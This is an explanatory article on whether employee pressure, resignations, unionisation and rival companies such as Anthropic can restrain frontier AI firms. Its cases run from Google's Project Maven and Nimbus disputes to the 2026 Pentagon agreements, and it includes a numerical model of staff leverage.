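# Employee pressure and competition for safety-minded researchers as a check on AI companies

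## How employees could restrain an AI company

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind and Meta. Each relies on a fairly small number of researchers, some of whom say openly that the technology they are building could lead to catastrophe. Since 2018, people who work on AI have petitioned their employers, refused projects, resigned publicly, founded a rival company and, most recently, tried to organise. Their demands have ranged from dropping a single military contract to slowing AI development as a whole.

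Whether employee pressure restrains AI companies depends a good deal on safety-minded researchers, meaning researchers on any team who would accept slower progress or lower pay to reduce the risk of catastrophic harm from AI. The optimistic argument is that few people know how to train a frontier model, every company wants them, and many of them care about safety. A company that behaved recklessly would therefore lose some of them to a more careful rival or have to pay them extra to stay (economists call this extra pay a compensating wage differential). Either would be expensive, so executives who foresaw this would behave better in advance, even if nobody resigned.

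Demis Hassabis, himself an employer of researchers as head of DeepMind, said in 2019 that they should "vote with their feet" because they were in short supply and each therefore had a lot of power. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) opens with this remark. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said in 2026 that companies are scared their staff will decide they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep people. He added that events may move too fast for legislation, so pressure from staff and the public has to provide some of the restraint. Wiblin was campaigning for more of this pressure, and his account of what executives fear is weaker evidence than a record of what they did.

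### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual terms for these disputes come from the economist Albert O. Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of an organisation that is getting worse can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or try to change it by objecting, which he called voice. Managers can tell from a departure that something is wrong, but not what. Employees who object give their reasons, but objecting takes time and effort, and they can lose their jobs for it. Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment that keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment, which gives their objections time to have an effect.

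Exit (leaving an organization) can weaken voice (objecting from within), because it removes the people who object. Hirschman's example was a declining state school. The parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, but they are also the ones whose complaints would have been most useful, and the state school has no financial reason to improve. Something similar could happen at an AI company if its most worried researchers keep resigning. Each resignation hurts the company, but it also leaves fewer people to argue for caution before the next risky launch. Managers may even welcome the departures. Hirschman noted that Latin American rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile, where they made less trouble.

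Leaving and protesting do not always work against each other. Hirschman returned to the subject in 1993 to explain events in East Germany, where mass emigration in 1989 led people who wanted to stay to protest in the streets. A researcher who resigns and publishes the reasons is trying to have a similar effect on colleagues.

Hirschman wrote mainly about customers and members, and employees are in a weaker position than either. A manager can treat an objection as disloyalty and punish it, so the most loyal employees may be the quietest. Scholars also disagree about when leaders respond to discontent. *Taking voice seriously*, a later reply to Hirschman, argues that leaders respond when members can leave easily or cannot leave at all, and respond less when leaving is possible but difficult. The paper is about voucher schemes for public goods, so its argument may not apply to firms. If it does,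 leaders would be less responsive to a researcher who could leave only by giving up very valuable shares.

### Five conditions for leverage

Leverage is the harm that staff can credibly threaten to do to a company by leaving, refusing work or speaking out. Belfield takes a similar definition of bargaining power from labour economics, which adds that each side must also be able to withstand its own losses if they reach no agreement. Staff have leverage over safety only if five conditions hold.

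To restrain an AI company, employees have to be hard to replace. When Belfield wrote, estimates of the world's supply of AI specialists ranged from about 22,400 to 300,000, mostly because there was no agreement on whom to count. Pay was a better sign of scarcity: specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock. Belfield expected universities to train many more specialists, and warned that their bargaining power would fall if supply outgrew demand or if companies moved from research towards implementation, which requires more common skills. Their bargaining power would also fall if AI systems took over much of the research.

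Employees also have to want the same thing, because if each researcher has a different complaint, management has no common demand to concede. Their preference has to be shared across the field, or a reckless company can hire researchers who don't hold it. Belfield thought the AI community's cohesion came partly from a shared culture and from attending the same few conferences, and he doubted that it would last if the field grew much larger.

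A less obvious requirement is that employees know what their company is doing. A researcher cannot object to another team cutting a safety test short unless someone tells them about it. Non-disclosure agreements, which Belfield found in wide use at technology companies, make this worse because they can keep people quiet even after they leave. Remaining colleagues and new recruits then decide whether to stay or join with less information than the person who left had.

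Employees must be able to coordinate, because one resignation may badly hurt the researcher who quits and barely affect the company. Few technology workers belong to unions, but they can coordinate through mailing lists, internal chat rooms and social media. In September 2026, Isaac and Conger reported in the New York Times (*Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*) that Anthropic employees were comparing notes in a group chat, that similar conversations were happening at OpenAI, Meta and Google, and that some workers were urging top executives to pause development.

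Finally, managers have to believe the threat. A researcher may hate a decision and still stay for the money, for their colleagues, or because they think they do more good inside. Fear of dismissal also makes a threat to speak out less believable, since a company can punish one or two people for a collective protest. *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024) records several cases of retaliation, including Amazon's firing of Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa after they publicly criticised its handling of Covid-19 and its environmental practices, including its sale of AI to oil companies.

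### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. A company wants to launch a model, and some of its researchers want it to wait for more safety testing. Waiting would cost the company $300 million. Forty researchers object, and replacing any one of them would cost $20 million in recruitment, pay and lost time. The company compares the cost of waiting with the loss it should expect from launching:

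expected loss = number who object × chance that each leaves × cost of replacing one

If each researcher leaves with probability 0.2, the expected loss is 40 × 0.2 × $20 million = $160 million. That is less than $300 million, so the company launches. It waits if the probability is above 0.375. At 0.5, for example, the expected loss is $400 million.

| Condition | Where it enters the example | What happens if it weakens |
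|---|---|---|
| Hard to replace | $20 million per researcher | At $5 million each, a 0.5 chance of leaving costs the company only $100 million |
| Shared preference | The forty who object | If fifteen object, the expected loss at 0.5 is $150 million |
| Knowledge | The same forty, who must learn of the plan in time | If ten find out, the expected loss at 0.5 is $100 million |
| Coordination | The rise from 0.2 to 0.5 when each expects others to leave too | Each decides alone, the chance stays at 0.2, and the company launches |
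| Credible threat | The probability as managers estimate it | Managers guess 0.2 when the truth is 0.5, launch, and lose about twenty people |

The $300 million is the cost of delay to the company, which is separate from the five conditions. The staff can force a delay only if it would cost the company less than their departure. Even if all forty were certain to leave, the company would lose $800 million, so they could not force a delay that cost $1 billion. In a close race between companies, the cost of delay could easily be the largest number in the calculation.

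Besides launching or waiting, the company could pay the researchers to stay. Suppose it offers each of the forty a retention payment of $5 million, which costs $200 million and reduces the chance of leaving from 0.5 to 0.1. The expected loss from departures is then $80 million, the total is $280 million, and the company launches after all. Ignoring the researchers was expensive, as the optimistic argument predicts, but the company spent the money on retention payments and skipped the safety testing.

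The same arithmetic applies to Hirschman's worry. If managers misjudge how researchers feel and twenty resign, only twenty objectors remain for the next launch. With a 0.5 probability of resigning, they represent an expected loss of $200 million, which is too little to stop a launch that would cost $300 million to delay. Carrying out the threat therefore weakens the next one, unless the departures alarm people who had not objected before or new recruits share the views of those who left.

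The formula's most important simplification is that it assigns the same $20 million cost to every departure. Losing a whole team in a week probably costs a company more than losing the same people over two years, which gives staff who can act together more leverage.

### Shares, vesting and tender offers

Much of a researcher's pay at these companies comes as equity, meaning shares or rights whose value follows the shares. An equity grant vests, which means that the employee comes to own it in instalments, often over about four years, and forfeits the rest by leaving earlier. For example, a researcher who received a four-year grant worth $8 million, vesting evenly, and resigned after one year would keep $2 million and give up $6 million. Even vested shares can be hard to sell while a company is private, because no stock exchange trades them. Private companies therefore sometimes arrange a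 tender offer, which lets staff sell some of their shares to investors at a set price. A stock-market listing gives staff a more regular way to sell, usually after a waiting period, and Isaac and Conger reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were planning one. Equity can make leaving expensive, and it also ties the researcher's wealth to the company's success, so it directly affects whether a threat to resign is credible.

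### Earlier research on protest by AI workers

Belfield's paper was an early attempt to explain why activism by AI workers had been succeeding. He reviewed cases from 2013 to 2019, including open letters against autonomous weapons, the founding of AI ethics and safety groups, and protests inside technology companies, and credited the successes to a coherent shared culture and scarce talent. Of five economic factors from labour research, he judged four favourable to the workers: their products needed constant maintenance, their skills were rare, demand for those skills was high, and they had shown some willingness to act together. He judged the fifth, the structure of bargaining, unfavourable, chiefly because the workers had no unions and had signed non-disclosure agreements.

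Belfield cites a small British survey from 2019 in which 16% of people working in AI reported having left a company over products they felt might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. The sample is too small to be strong evidence, and it covers British technology workers in general, few of whom were likely to be training frontier models. Still, the survey comes unusually close to measuring exit because respondents reported what they had done, whereas most later surveys measure beliefs.

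Nedzhvetskaya and Tan collected more than 300 collective actions by technology workers between 2010 and 2020 and found 25 that directly involved AI, ten of which were protests against specific corporate contracts. They used these cases to build a model of how a workplace handles a reported harm. Someone identifies the harm, management decides what to do about it, and a response follows. Workers turn to collective action when they lack the individual power to change the result. The workers justified their right to a say in three ways: the system harmed them personally, they had built it and wanted control over its use, or they understood it better than the people making the decision. Gig workers in these cases mostly relied on the first justification, and software engineers on the second. A researcher who thinks that advanced AI might kill everyone can make all three claims, which is unusual.

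The archive's compilers acknowledge that it is biased. They searched in English and included only actions reported in a news publication, and 58% of all the actions took place at seven large American companies. A private conversation with a manager that stopped a bad project would not appear in the archive, nor would a failed complaint that never reached a journalist. The 25 cases therefore cannot be used to calculate a success rate.

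The disputes are also limited in subject matter. They concern military and police contracts, immigration enforcement, climate change, and the pay and treatment of gig workers. A contract is a convenient target because a company can cancel it and lose only that revenue. Slowing the development of frontier models would affect the whole business and could give a competitor the lead. Employees who can get a contract canceled may have far too little leverage to slow that development.

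### What AI researchers believe about the risk

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that questions people who have published at leading AI conferences and journals. Its latest is from December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026. According to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, on the Czech site SMARTmania, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the mean was 18%. There were 1,489 answers, and roughly a tenth of the people contacted replied.

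The previous round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them answered a question of this kind, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The apparent doubling of concern since then could come partly or entirely from comparing different versions of the question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods explains that respondents receive different versions at random, and that the three versions already had medians of 5% or 10% in 2023.

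When a survey has a low response rate, worried people may have been more likely to reply. It is hard to tell how much that matters here, but self-selection can change such numbers substantially. Before the discussion at the Harvard event began, the audience gave a median of about 50% on a nearly identical question, ten times the 2023 researchers' figure, and the paper attributes the gap partly to who chose to come. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* found a number close to the AI Impacts median with a different group and question. Its median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100, assuming AI progresses rapidly up to 2030. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

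A more recent but much smaller poll, conducted online by the trade publication Cybernews between 1 and 9 October 2026, asked 103 AI researchers about policy. Nearly 40% wanted the development of the most advanced systems slowed, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, on the Romanian site Playtech. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same poll, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping development. Nearly two-thirds of respondents found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but 48.5% expected AI's long-run effect to be fairly or very good.

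All of these samples are drawn from wider groups than the few companies whose conduct is in question. For staff at those companies, there are only individual statements. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. In interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, summarised by SMARTmania, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at no less than 10%. Palisade had published twelve interviews at the time of SMARTmania's summary. It found people through its own contacts, took a disproportionate number from safety teams, and says the sample is unrepresentative.

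Nanda's interview also shows why employees' fear of the technology gives them so little leverage over their employers. Asked why he stays, he said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risks. Someone who reasons this way can have more reason to stay if they think the danger is greater, and an employer who knows this has less reason to worry that they will resign. To measure leverage, a survey would have to ask staff at frontier AI companies what their employer would need to do before they quit, and how much money they would be willing to give up.

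### Judging whether pressure worked

Pressure from staff can end in four ways. The company may reverse a decision that staff objected to, such as a contract, a launch or a dismissal. It may change a rule that also governs later decisions, such as a term in employment contracts or a procedure for approving new models. It may change only its public position, with a statement or promise that doesn't commit it to anything specific. Finally, it may change nothing.

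A reversal can be the most fragile victory, even though it looks like the biggest, because the company remains free to do the same thing again. In 2018, two Google employees who were circulating a protest against a censored search engine for China complained of "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole", in which staff have to fight each bad project as it appears. A rule spares staff these repeated fights for as long as the company keeps it. After 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out for a day in November 2018 over sexual harassment, the company stopped forcing its full-time staff to take disputes to private arbitration. Public positions are the hardest to assess. When 50 researchers announced a boycott of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology in 2018 over a suspected autonomous weapons project, the institute soon declared that it would not work on such weapons, but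 the declaration doesn't show whether it gave up a plan or never had one.

A concession that follows a protest may also have other causes. In 2020 Microsoft employees asked the company to cancel its contract with the Seattle police. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan write that Microsoft ignored the demand and then, the following month, banned the use of its facial recognition software, which was not what the employees had asked for. The employees may have influenced that decision, but managers could have been responding to the protests against police violence in the United States at the time, to customers or to the prospect of legislation.

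Staff and the public often react to the same news. The Google walkout followed a New York Times report of a $90 million payout to a departing executive, which would have embarrassed the company even without a walkout. Belfield says only that the walkout "contributed to" the end of forced arbitration, which is about as much as the sequence of events can support. Staff may also choose to protest when they sense that management is already wavering, in which case the protest does little to cause the decision that follows.

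Outsiders can also underestimate employees' influence. If executives drop a plan because they expect a revolt, nobody petitions or resigns, and outsiders have nothing to record. The timing of protests and company decisions is therefore weak evidence for or against employee influence. Better evidence would be internal messages or testimony showing what the decision-makers worried about, a concession that matches the details of the staff's demand and nobody else's, or a rival company that faced the same public criticism without a staff protest and did not give way.

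## Google staff and military AI, 2018 to 2026

Protesting staff at an AI company had their best-known success in 2018, when Google gave up a Pentagon contract called Project Maven after thousands of its employees objected. Google then published principles that ruled out work on weapons. It dropped that pledge in February 2025, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks, although hundreds of employees had asked it not to.

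### Project Maven

Under Project Maven, the Pentagon used AI to analyse footage from surveillance drones. This analysis was part of the military's targeting process, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). A petition by Google staff against the company's Maven contract had just over 3,100 signatures when news of it broke in April 2018. By mid-May it had nearly 4,000, Gizmodo reported in *Google employees resign in protest against Pentagon contract* (2018). The signatories wanted Google to cancel the contract immediately and adopt a policy against future military work.

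Some employees also resigned. HotHardware's *Google Workers Resign Over Project Maven AI Designed For US Defense Department* put the number at a dozen or more, while Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, wrote of dozens. One of them told Gizmodo that they had become steadily less impressed by how management treated people's concerns. In Hirschman's terms, they turned from voice to exit when voice seemed to be failing. Google's sponsorship of a conservative political conference and concerns about diversity also contributed to the resignations, according to Privacy International's *Google employees resign to protest work for US military*.

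On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, said the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. That afternoon a celebratory email went out to the more than 4,000 people who had signed by then. According to Bloomberg News' *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018), the email also quoted her as saying that Google would not pursue similar contracts with the Defense Department.

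Six days later Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the AI principles. Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The employees had asked for more. Google let the contract run to its end, and Pichai said the company would keep working with the military in areas like veterans' health care and search and rescue. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out that he did not explain who would hold Google to the principles.

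Whether the weapons pledge even covered Maven is debatable, since software that analyses drone footage is not itself a weapon. The principles also left room for judgement by listing factors that Google said it would weigh, including whether it was supplying general-purpose tools or building something specially for a customer. Most of the later disputes concerned general-purpose tools.

### Why the pressure worked in 2018

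Staff pressure probably caused Google's decision on Maven. The petition asked Google to end the Maven contract and set a policy on later ones, and within about two months Google had agreed to a version of each. Press coverage also mattered, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the staff, because much of it was about their petition and resignations.

Google could also make this concession fairly easily. It only had to let one contract lapse, without breaking an agreement or withdrawing a product, and the principles left it free to seek other military work. Bloomberg News reported that the dispute threatened larger cloud contracts with the Pentagon, so continuing with Maven was not obviously the best commercial choice. The protesters had much less effect on the Pentagon than on Google. Maven continued without the company, and Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise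 over IDF and US military tech* says that the military has reportedly used it for targeting in the Iran war.

The scarcity of skilled staff that Belfield described also favoured them. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, said in 2026 that layoffs and cost-cutting had since weakened employees' bargaining power, and that managers hoped AI might replace engineers. She also said that Google had learned from Maven how to make organising harder. Google closed many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network, the kind of channels where thousands of people can find and sign a petition.

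### Project Nimbus and the end of the weapons pledge

In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to supply the Israeli government with cloud computing and AI services. On 16 April 2024 employees opposed to it held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. Google fired about 28 people that week and more in the following days. The protest group No Tech for Apartheid put the total at about 50, which Google had not confirmed when the press reported it.

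Google said everyone it dismissed had taken part in disruption inside its buildings. Some of the dismissed workers replied that many of them had never entered the offices. They complained to the US labour board that Google had retaliated against protected activity. The newsletter HR NEWS traced the dispute in the autumn of 2026 and found no public report of an outcome.

Nimbus was much harder to drop than Maven. According to HR NEWS, The Intercept obtained a 2020 email in which a Google lawyer warned that the company would be accepting a "non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government". Other investigative reporting found that Google and Amazon could not restrict how Israel used their products. To give in to the protesters, Google would have had to break an agreement that it and its competitor Amazon had with the Israeli government.

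It was also less clear what staff were objecting to. TIME saw a draft contract under which Google would advise Israel's defence ministry on its use of the cloud, but found no evidence that the ministry used Google's technology for targeting. Google said that Nimbus was not directed at sensitive or classified military work relevant to weapons or intelligence.

Protest without disruption was no more successful. In May 2024, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of its staff, signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, deny military users access to DeepMind's technology, and create an internal body to prevent such use in future. Months later, four employees said they had received no meaningful response, according to Engadget's *DeepMind workers urge Google to drop military contracts*.

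DeepMind's staff had particular reason to expect limits on military work. When Google bought the company in 2014, the agreement ruled out military and intelligence uses of its technology, according to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive. In 2018 DeepMind also pledged not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Hassabis and Jeff Dean, now Google's chief scientist, signed the pledge personally.

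On 4 February 2025 Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles, less than seven years after publishing them. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, Google's *Responsible AI*, which cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. He later said in an interview that nothing had changed about the principles. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, pointed out the contradiction in an internal channel, and many colleagues said they were disappointed. The weapons pledge had seemed the most durable result of the Maven protest because it also applied to later contracts, but nobody outside Google could enforce it.

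### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In early 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

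Employees at Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked the leaders of both companies to stand together and refuse the same two uses. Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026), a blog repost, counts 573 current Google employees and 93 from OpenAI as signatories as of 28 February. Some signed anonymously, but only after the organisers had confirmed their employment. The total later approached 1,000.

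The letter was an attempt to solve a coordination problem. Suppose Google and OpenAI would each prefer to refuse the Pentagon's terms, but each expects the other to accept. A company that refused would then lose the contract, and perhaps be punished as Anthropic was, while the Pentagon got what it wanted from the other. Both companies therefore accept, even though both would have refused if each had been sure the other would too. The signatories accused the government of exploiting this fear with a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand", as TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reports.

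Many employees made their position known by signing the letter, but the decision to sign the contracts belonged to executives, and neither company could be sure from the letter what the other's management would do. The letter also covered only two suppliers. Elon Musk's xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, so the government would still have had a willing company if Google and OpenAI had both refused.

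OpenAI signed a deal soon after Anthropic's refusal, although it had publicly supported Anthropic's two limits. Its employees protested, at least one senior person resigned and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it.

Google followed in April. Before it signed, about 600 employees sent management a second letter, which asked it to reject all classified work. More than 20 directors and vice presidents signed openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. One DeepMind researcher estimated that the letter later reached about 1,000 signatures. Google told its staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military and would continue to.

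The agreement lets the Pentagon use Gemini for any lawful government purpose. Under the contract, the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that the Pentagon has no enforceable obligation to comply. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said that Google must also adjust its safety filters if they block something lawful that the government wants to do. He said OpenAI's contract seemed to give a firmer guarantee against some kinds of surveillance, though he had seen only a small part of it.

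Staff objected at both Google and OpenAI, but only OpenAI made some concessions. It was also losing customers and getting far more public criticism, which suggests that these pressures were a large part of the reason, though two companies are too few to be sure. Google also had the advantage of signing later. By then it could say that its competitors had accepted similar terms, and some of the outrage had already been directed at OpenAI.

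### Turner's campaign inside DeepMind

Turner spent months trying to prevent the agreement, as he describes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. He wrote a 25-page proposal with alternative contract terms and ways to oversee them. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner an answer. Turner says managers had insisted that Google would not sign, and he learned from a group chat at 11:45 at night that it had. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan said many other employees did not know about the deal because Google had not announced it internally.

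Turner's main hope was Dean, Google's 30th employee, who helps lead the work on Gemini. Turner organised a petition asking Dean to fight the deal, and more than 250 people at DeepMind signed it, according to the post *Why I left Google DeepMind*, published under the name turntrout. Dean had spoken publicly against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and he signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner wanted Dean to threaten to resign and believes that Dean could have stopped the agreement this way. Because the agreement has no binding limits, Turner infers that Dean never made the threat.

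This is a guess about private conversations. Dean may have threatened to leave and failed, or decided that he could do more good by staying. Still, Turner is probably right that losing one person like Dean would worry Google more than several hundred signatures from people who intended to stay. If so, the staff's leverage depended heavily on a few senior people, who also had the closest ties to the company. Turner resigned in June 2026 without another job. He concluded that society cannot rely on principled individuals to stand firm and needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation.

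### The union drive in London

In May 2026 DeepMind employees in London, hoping to make their objections harder to ignore, asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, as representatives of about 1,000 staff. The CWU said that 98% of its members who voted at DeepMind supported the move. Google pointed out that there had been no vote among employees generally.

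*UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the employees wanted Google to stop supplying AI to the US and Israeli militaries, restore the weapons pledge, create an independent ethics body, and give individuals the right to refuse work on moral grounds. Some discussed "research strikes", in which they would stop doing work that improved Gemini.

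Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily, but agreed to meet them through Acas, the public body that mediates British workplace disputes. The talks could lead to a ballot of all eligible staff. LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reports that formal bargaining would cover pay, hours and holidays, but not business strategy or corporate governance. The unions could therefore win the ballot and still have no formal say over military contracts, although recognition would make it easier for staff to act together. In November a third union, Prospect, reached an agreement with Google that lets it speak to the company's employees across the UK (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*).

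By 1 December the ballot was near, and the number of DeepMind staff it would cover had risen to 1,200. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, argues that the company cannot easily replace its researchers and that it worries about losing them. She notes that it has had no layoffs in years. If she is right, the weak technology labour market that Laura Nolan described may not affect these researchers. Steinhorn relies mainly on people who support the union, so her account of management's nervousness should be read with some caution.

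### The resignations of October 2026

Two more DeepMind employees resigned publicly that October. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher, said that Google's oversight was not good enough for it to deploy AI responsibly in classified settings, and that the company seemed to have no right to veto how the Pentagon used its models. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had spent three years applying machine learning to electricity grids, told the BBC that Google's growing military work made her "feel ashamed to work at Google".

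A Google spokesperson replied that the company reviews its public-sector contracts for compliance with its policies and AI principles. In the full statement, published in Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*, the spokesperson also said that employees have dedicated channels for raising concerns and that Google's policies prohibit retaliation. Liguori said colleagues were nonetheless afraid to speak. tportal's *Pobuna u Googleovu AI carstvu* reports that a DeepMind researcher of Palestinian origin had already brought a legal claim that the company unfairly dismissed him for protesting against its work for Israel, and that Google disputes the claim.

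Before she left, Liguori helped to organise a demonstration outside the London office in February, and when Google announced the Pentagon agreement she used sick leave and holiday to stop working. Afterwards she said that petitions had not been enough and that the staff should have gone on strike.

She may have won a smaller concession. Her contract barred her for life from criticising DeepMind, and she made its terms public when she resigned. Steinhorn reports that the company is now looking to amend these clauses in existing contracts. That would help later critics speak, but the Pentagon agreement has not changed.

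### How far this applies to catastrophic risk

Liguori told an interviewer that the danger lay in choices people were making now, and that talk of rogue AI distracted from those choices. Most of the protests at Google were similarly about a customer and how it might use the technology. An employee who fears that more capable models could themselves cause a catastrophe is objecting to the research programme, which is much harder for a company to give up than a contract.

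Limiting military work is a smaller concession to employees than slowing research, but even that had become riskier for Google by 2026. In 2018, Google risked some Pentagon business by conceding. By 2026, it had seen the government punish Anthropic for refusing similar terms, and it knew that several competitors had accepted them. A company that slowed its research on its own would face the same problem with competitors on a larger scale.

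Staff may also find it harder to agree. Liguori thought most DeepMind employees supported limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but that they were much more divided over military work in general, because many accepted the argument that the West must defend itself against Russia and China. The same argument can be made against slowing AI research. Staff can also see fairly easily whether a company has renewed a contract, but they might disagree for months about whether it had really slowed down.

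However, the people who build Gemini have never gone on strike, so the failures of 2024 to 2026 do not show what a strike by them would achieve. Most of those who objected signed petitions and kept working, and the few who resigned did so individually.

Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who worked on tools for designing chips, resigned in September 2026. He thought that AI was already progressing too fast, and Financial Express' *'Want future work to be pro-human'* reports that he found it "practically impossible" to move to a Google project that would not speed it up further. He had fewer options within Google than employees who objected to Maven, who could ask to work on something else.

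## Anthropic: leaving OpenAI to found a rival

Employees who cannot change their company from inside can leave and start a competitor. The main example in AI is Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021 because they wanted a company that put safety first. By 2026 it was training some of the most capable models in the world. Safety-minded researchers therefore have a prominent employer that claims to share their concerns, but the race they worry about has another strong competitor.

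### Who left OpenAI, and why

OpenAI announced on 29 December 2020 that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) credits him with pioneering GPT-3, the language model that ChatGPT developed from. OpenAI said that he and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. These colleagues included his sister Daniela Amodei, who oversaw safety and policy, the policy director Jack Clark, and Tom Brown, who had led the engineering of GPT-3. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* counts seven Anthropic co-founders, all former OpenAI employees, often in senior positions.

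Anthropic's founders said little against OpenAI at first. When the company announced its first $124 million of funding in May 2021, it described its plans for more reliable AI systems and did not criticize OpenAI. The founders later told Vox that they had wanted to build a safety-first company from the ground up. OpenAI declined to comment.

Amodei gave a fuller explanation to the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024. He denied a rumour that the group had left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, and said he had never objected to selling AI products, but had disagreed about how to do it. He had concluded that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive, and that he should leave with people he trusted and pursue his own. In Hirschman's terms, he had given up on voice. This is a founder's account, given years later, of why his company needed to exist, but it fits what the group did.

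The departures don't seem to have made OpenAI more cautious. It lost several of its most worried senior people at once, and less than two years later it launched ChatGPT.

### How a rival could restrain the others

The founders thought serious safety research required access to the most advanced models, so they had to build such models themselves. They also hoped to influence competitors through what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which one company shows that it can take precautions and still compete, and customers, regulators and job applicants then expect the same from the others.

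Job applicants are the most important source of pressure in this case. Dario Amodei told Lex Fridman that Anthropic had invested early in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, when it had no commercial use, and that researchers joined because of it. He encouraged them to tell the companies they had turned down why, and says that some of those companies then set up interpretability teams too.

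A more careful rival that is hiring could strengthen staff's leverage. In the earlier worked example, forty objectors would each cost $20 million to replace, and each had a 0.2 chance of leaving. The expected loss was $160 million, too little to stop a launch that would cost $300 million to delay. If the rival raises the chance of leaving to 0.4, the expected loss becomes 40 × 0.4 × $20 million = $320 million, and the company waits.

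If half of the forty had moved to the rival a year ago, the remaining twenty would represent an expected loss of only $160 million, less than the $300 million cost of waiting, so the company would launch. The rival may also make waiting more expensive by winning customers in the meantime. If waiting cost $400 million, even the original forty could not stop the launch.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, started a different kind of rival in 2024. He left OpenAI that May, six months after voting to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. His reasons were still unknown in June, when former employees spoke out in TIME's *Two Former OpenAI Employees On the Need for Whistleblower Protections*. That same month, he and two partners founded Safe Superintelligence. To protect its research from commercial pressure, the company planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe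 AI far more capable than people.

Investors gave Safe Superintelligence $1 billion within three months of its founding, when it had about ten employees. With so few jobs and no product, it could hardly take staff or customers from a competitor. Anthropic accepted commercial pressure in exchange for much more influence. Even Sutskever was less sure of his plan by late 2025, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Safe Superintelligence might release something earlier than planned.

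### Did other companies follow Anthropic?

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the policy, once a model became capable of a specified kind of harm, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, Anthropic could not progress further until it had matching safeguards. OpenAI published a comparable Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Meta published its framework in February 2025, and Elon Musk's xAI published a draft of its own the same month.

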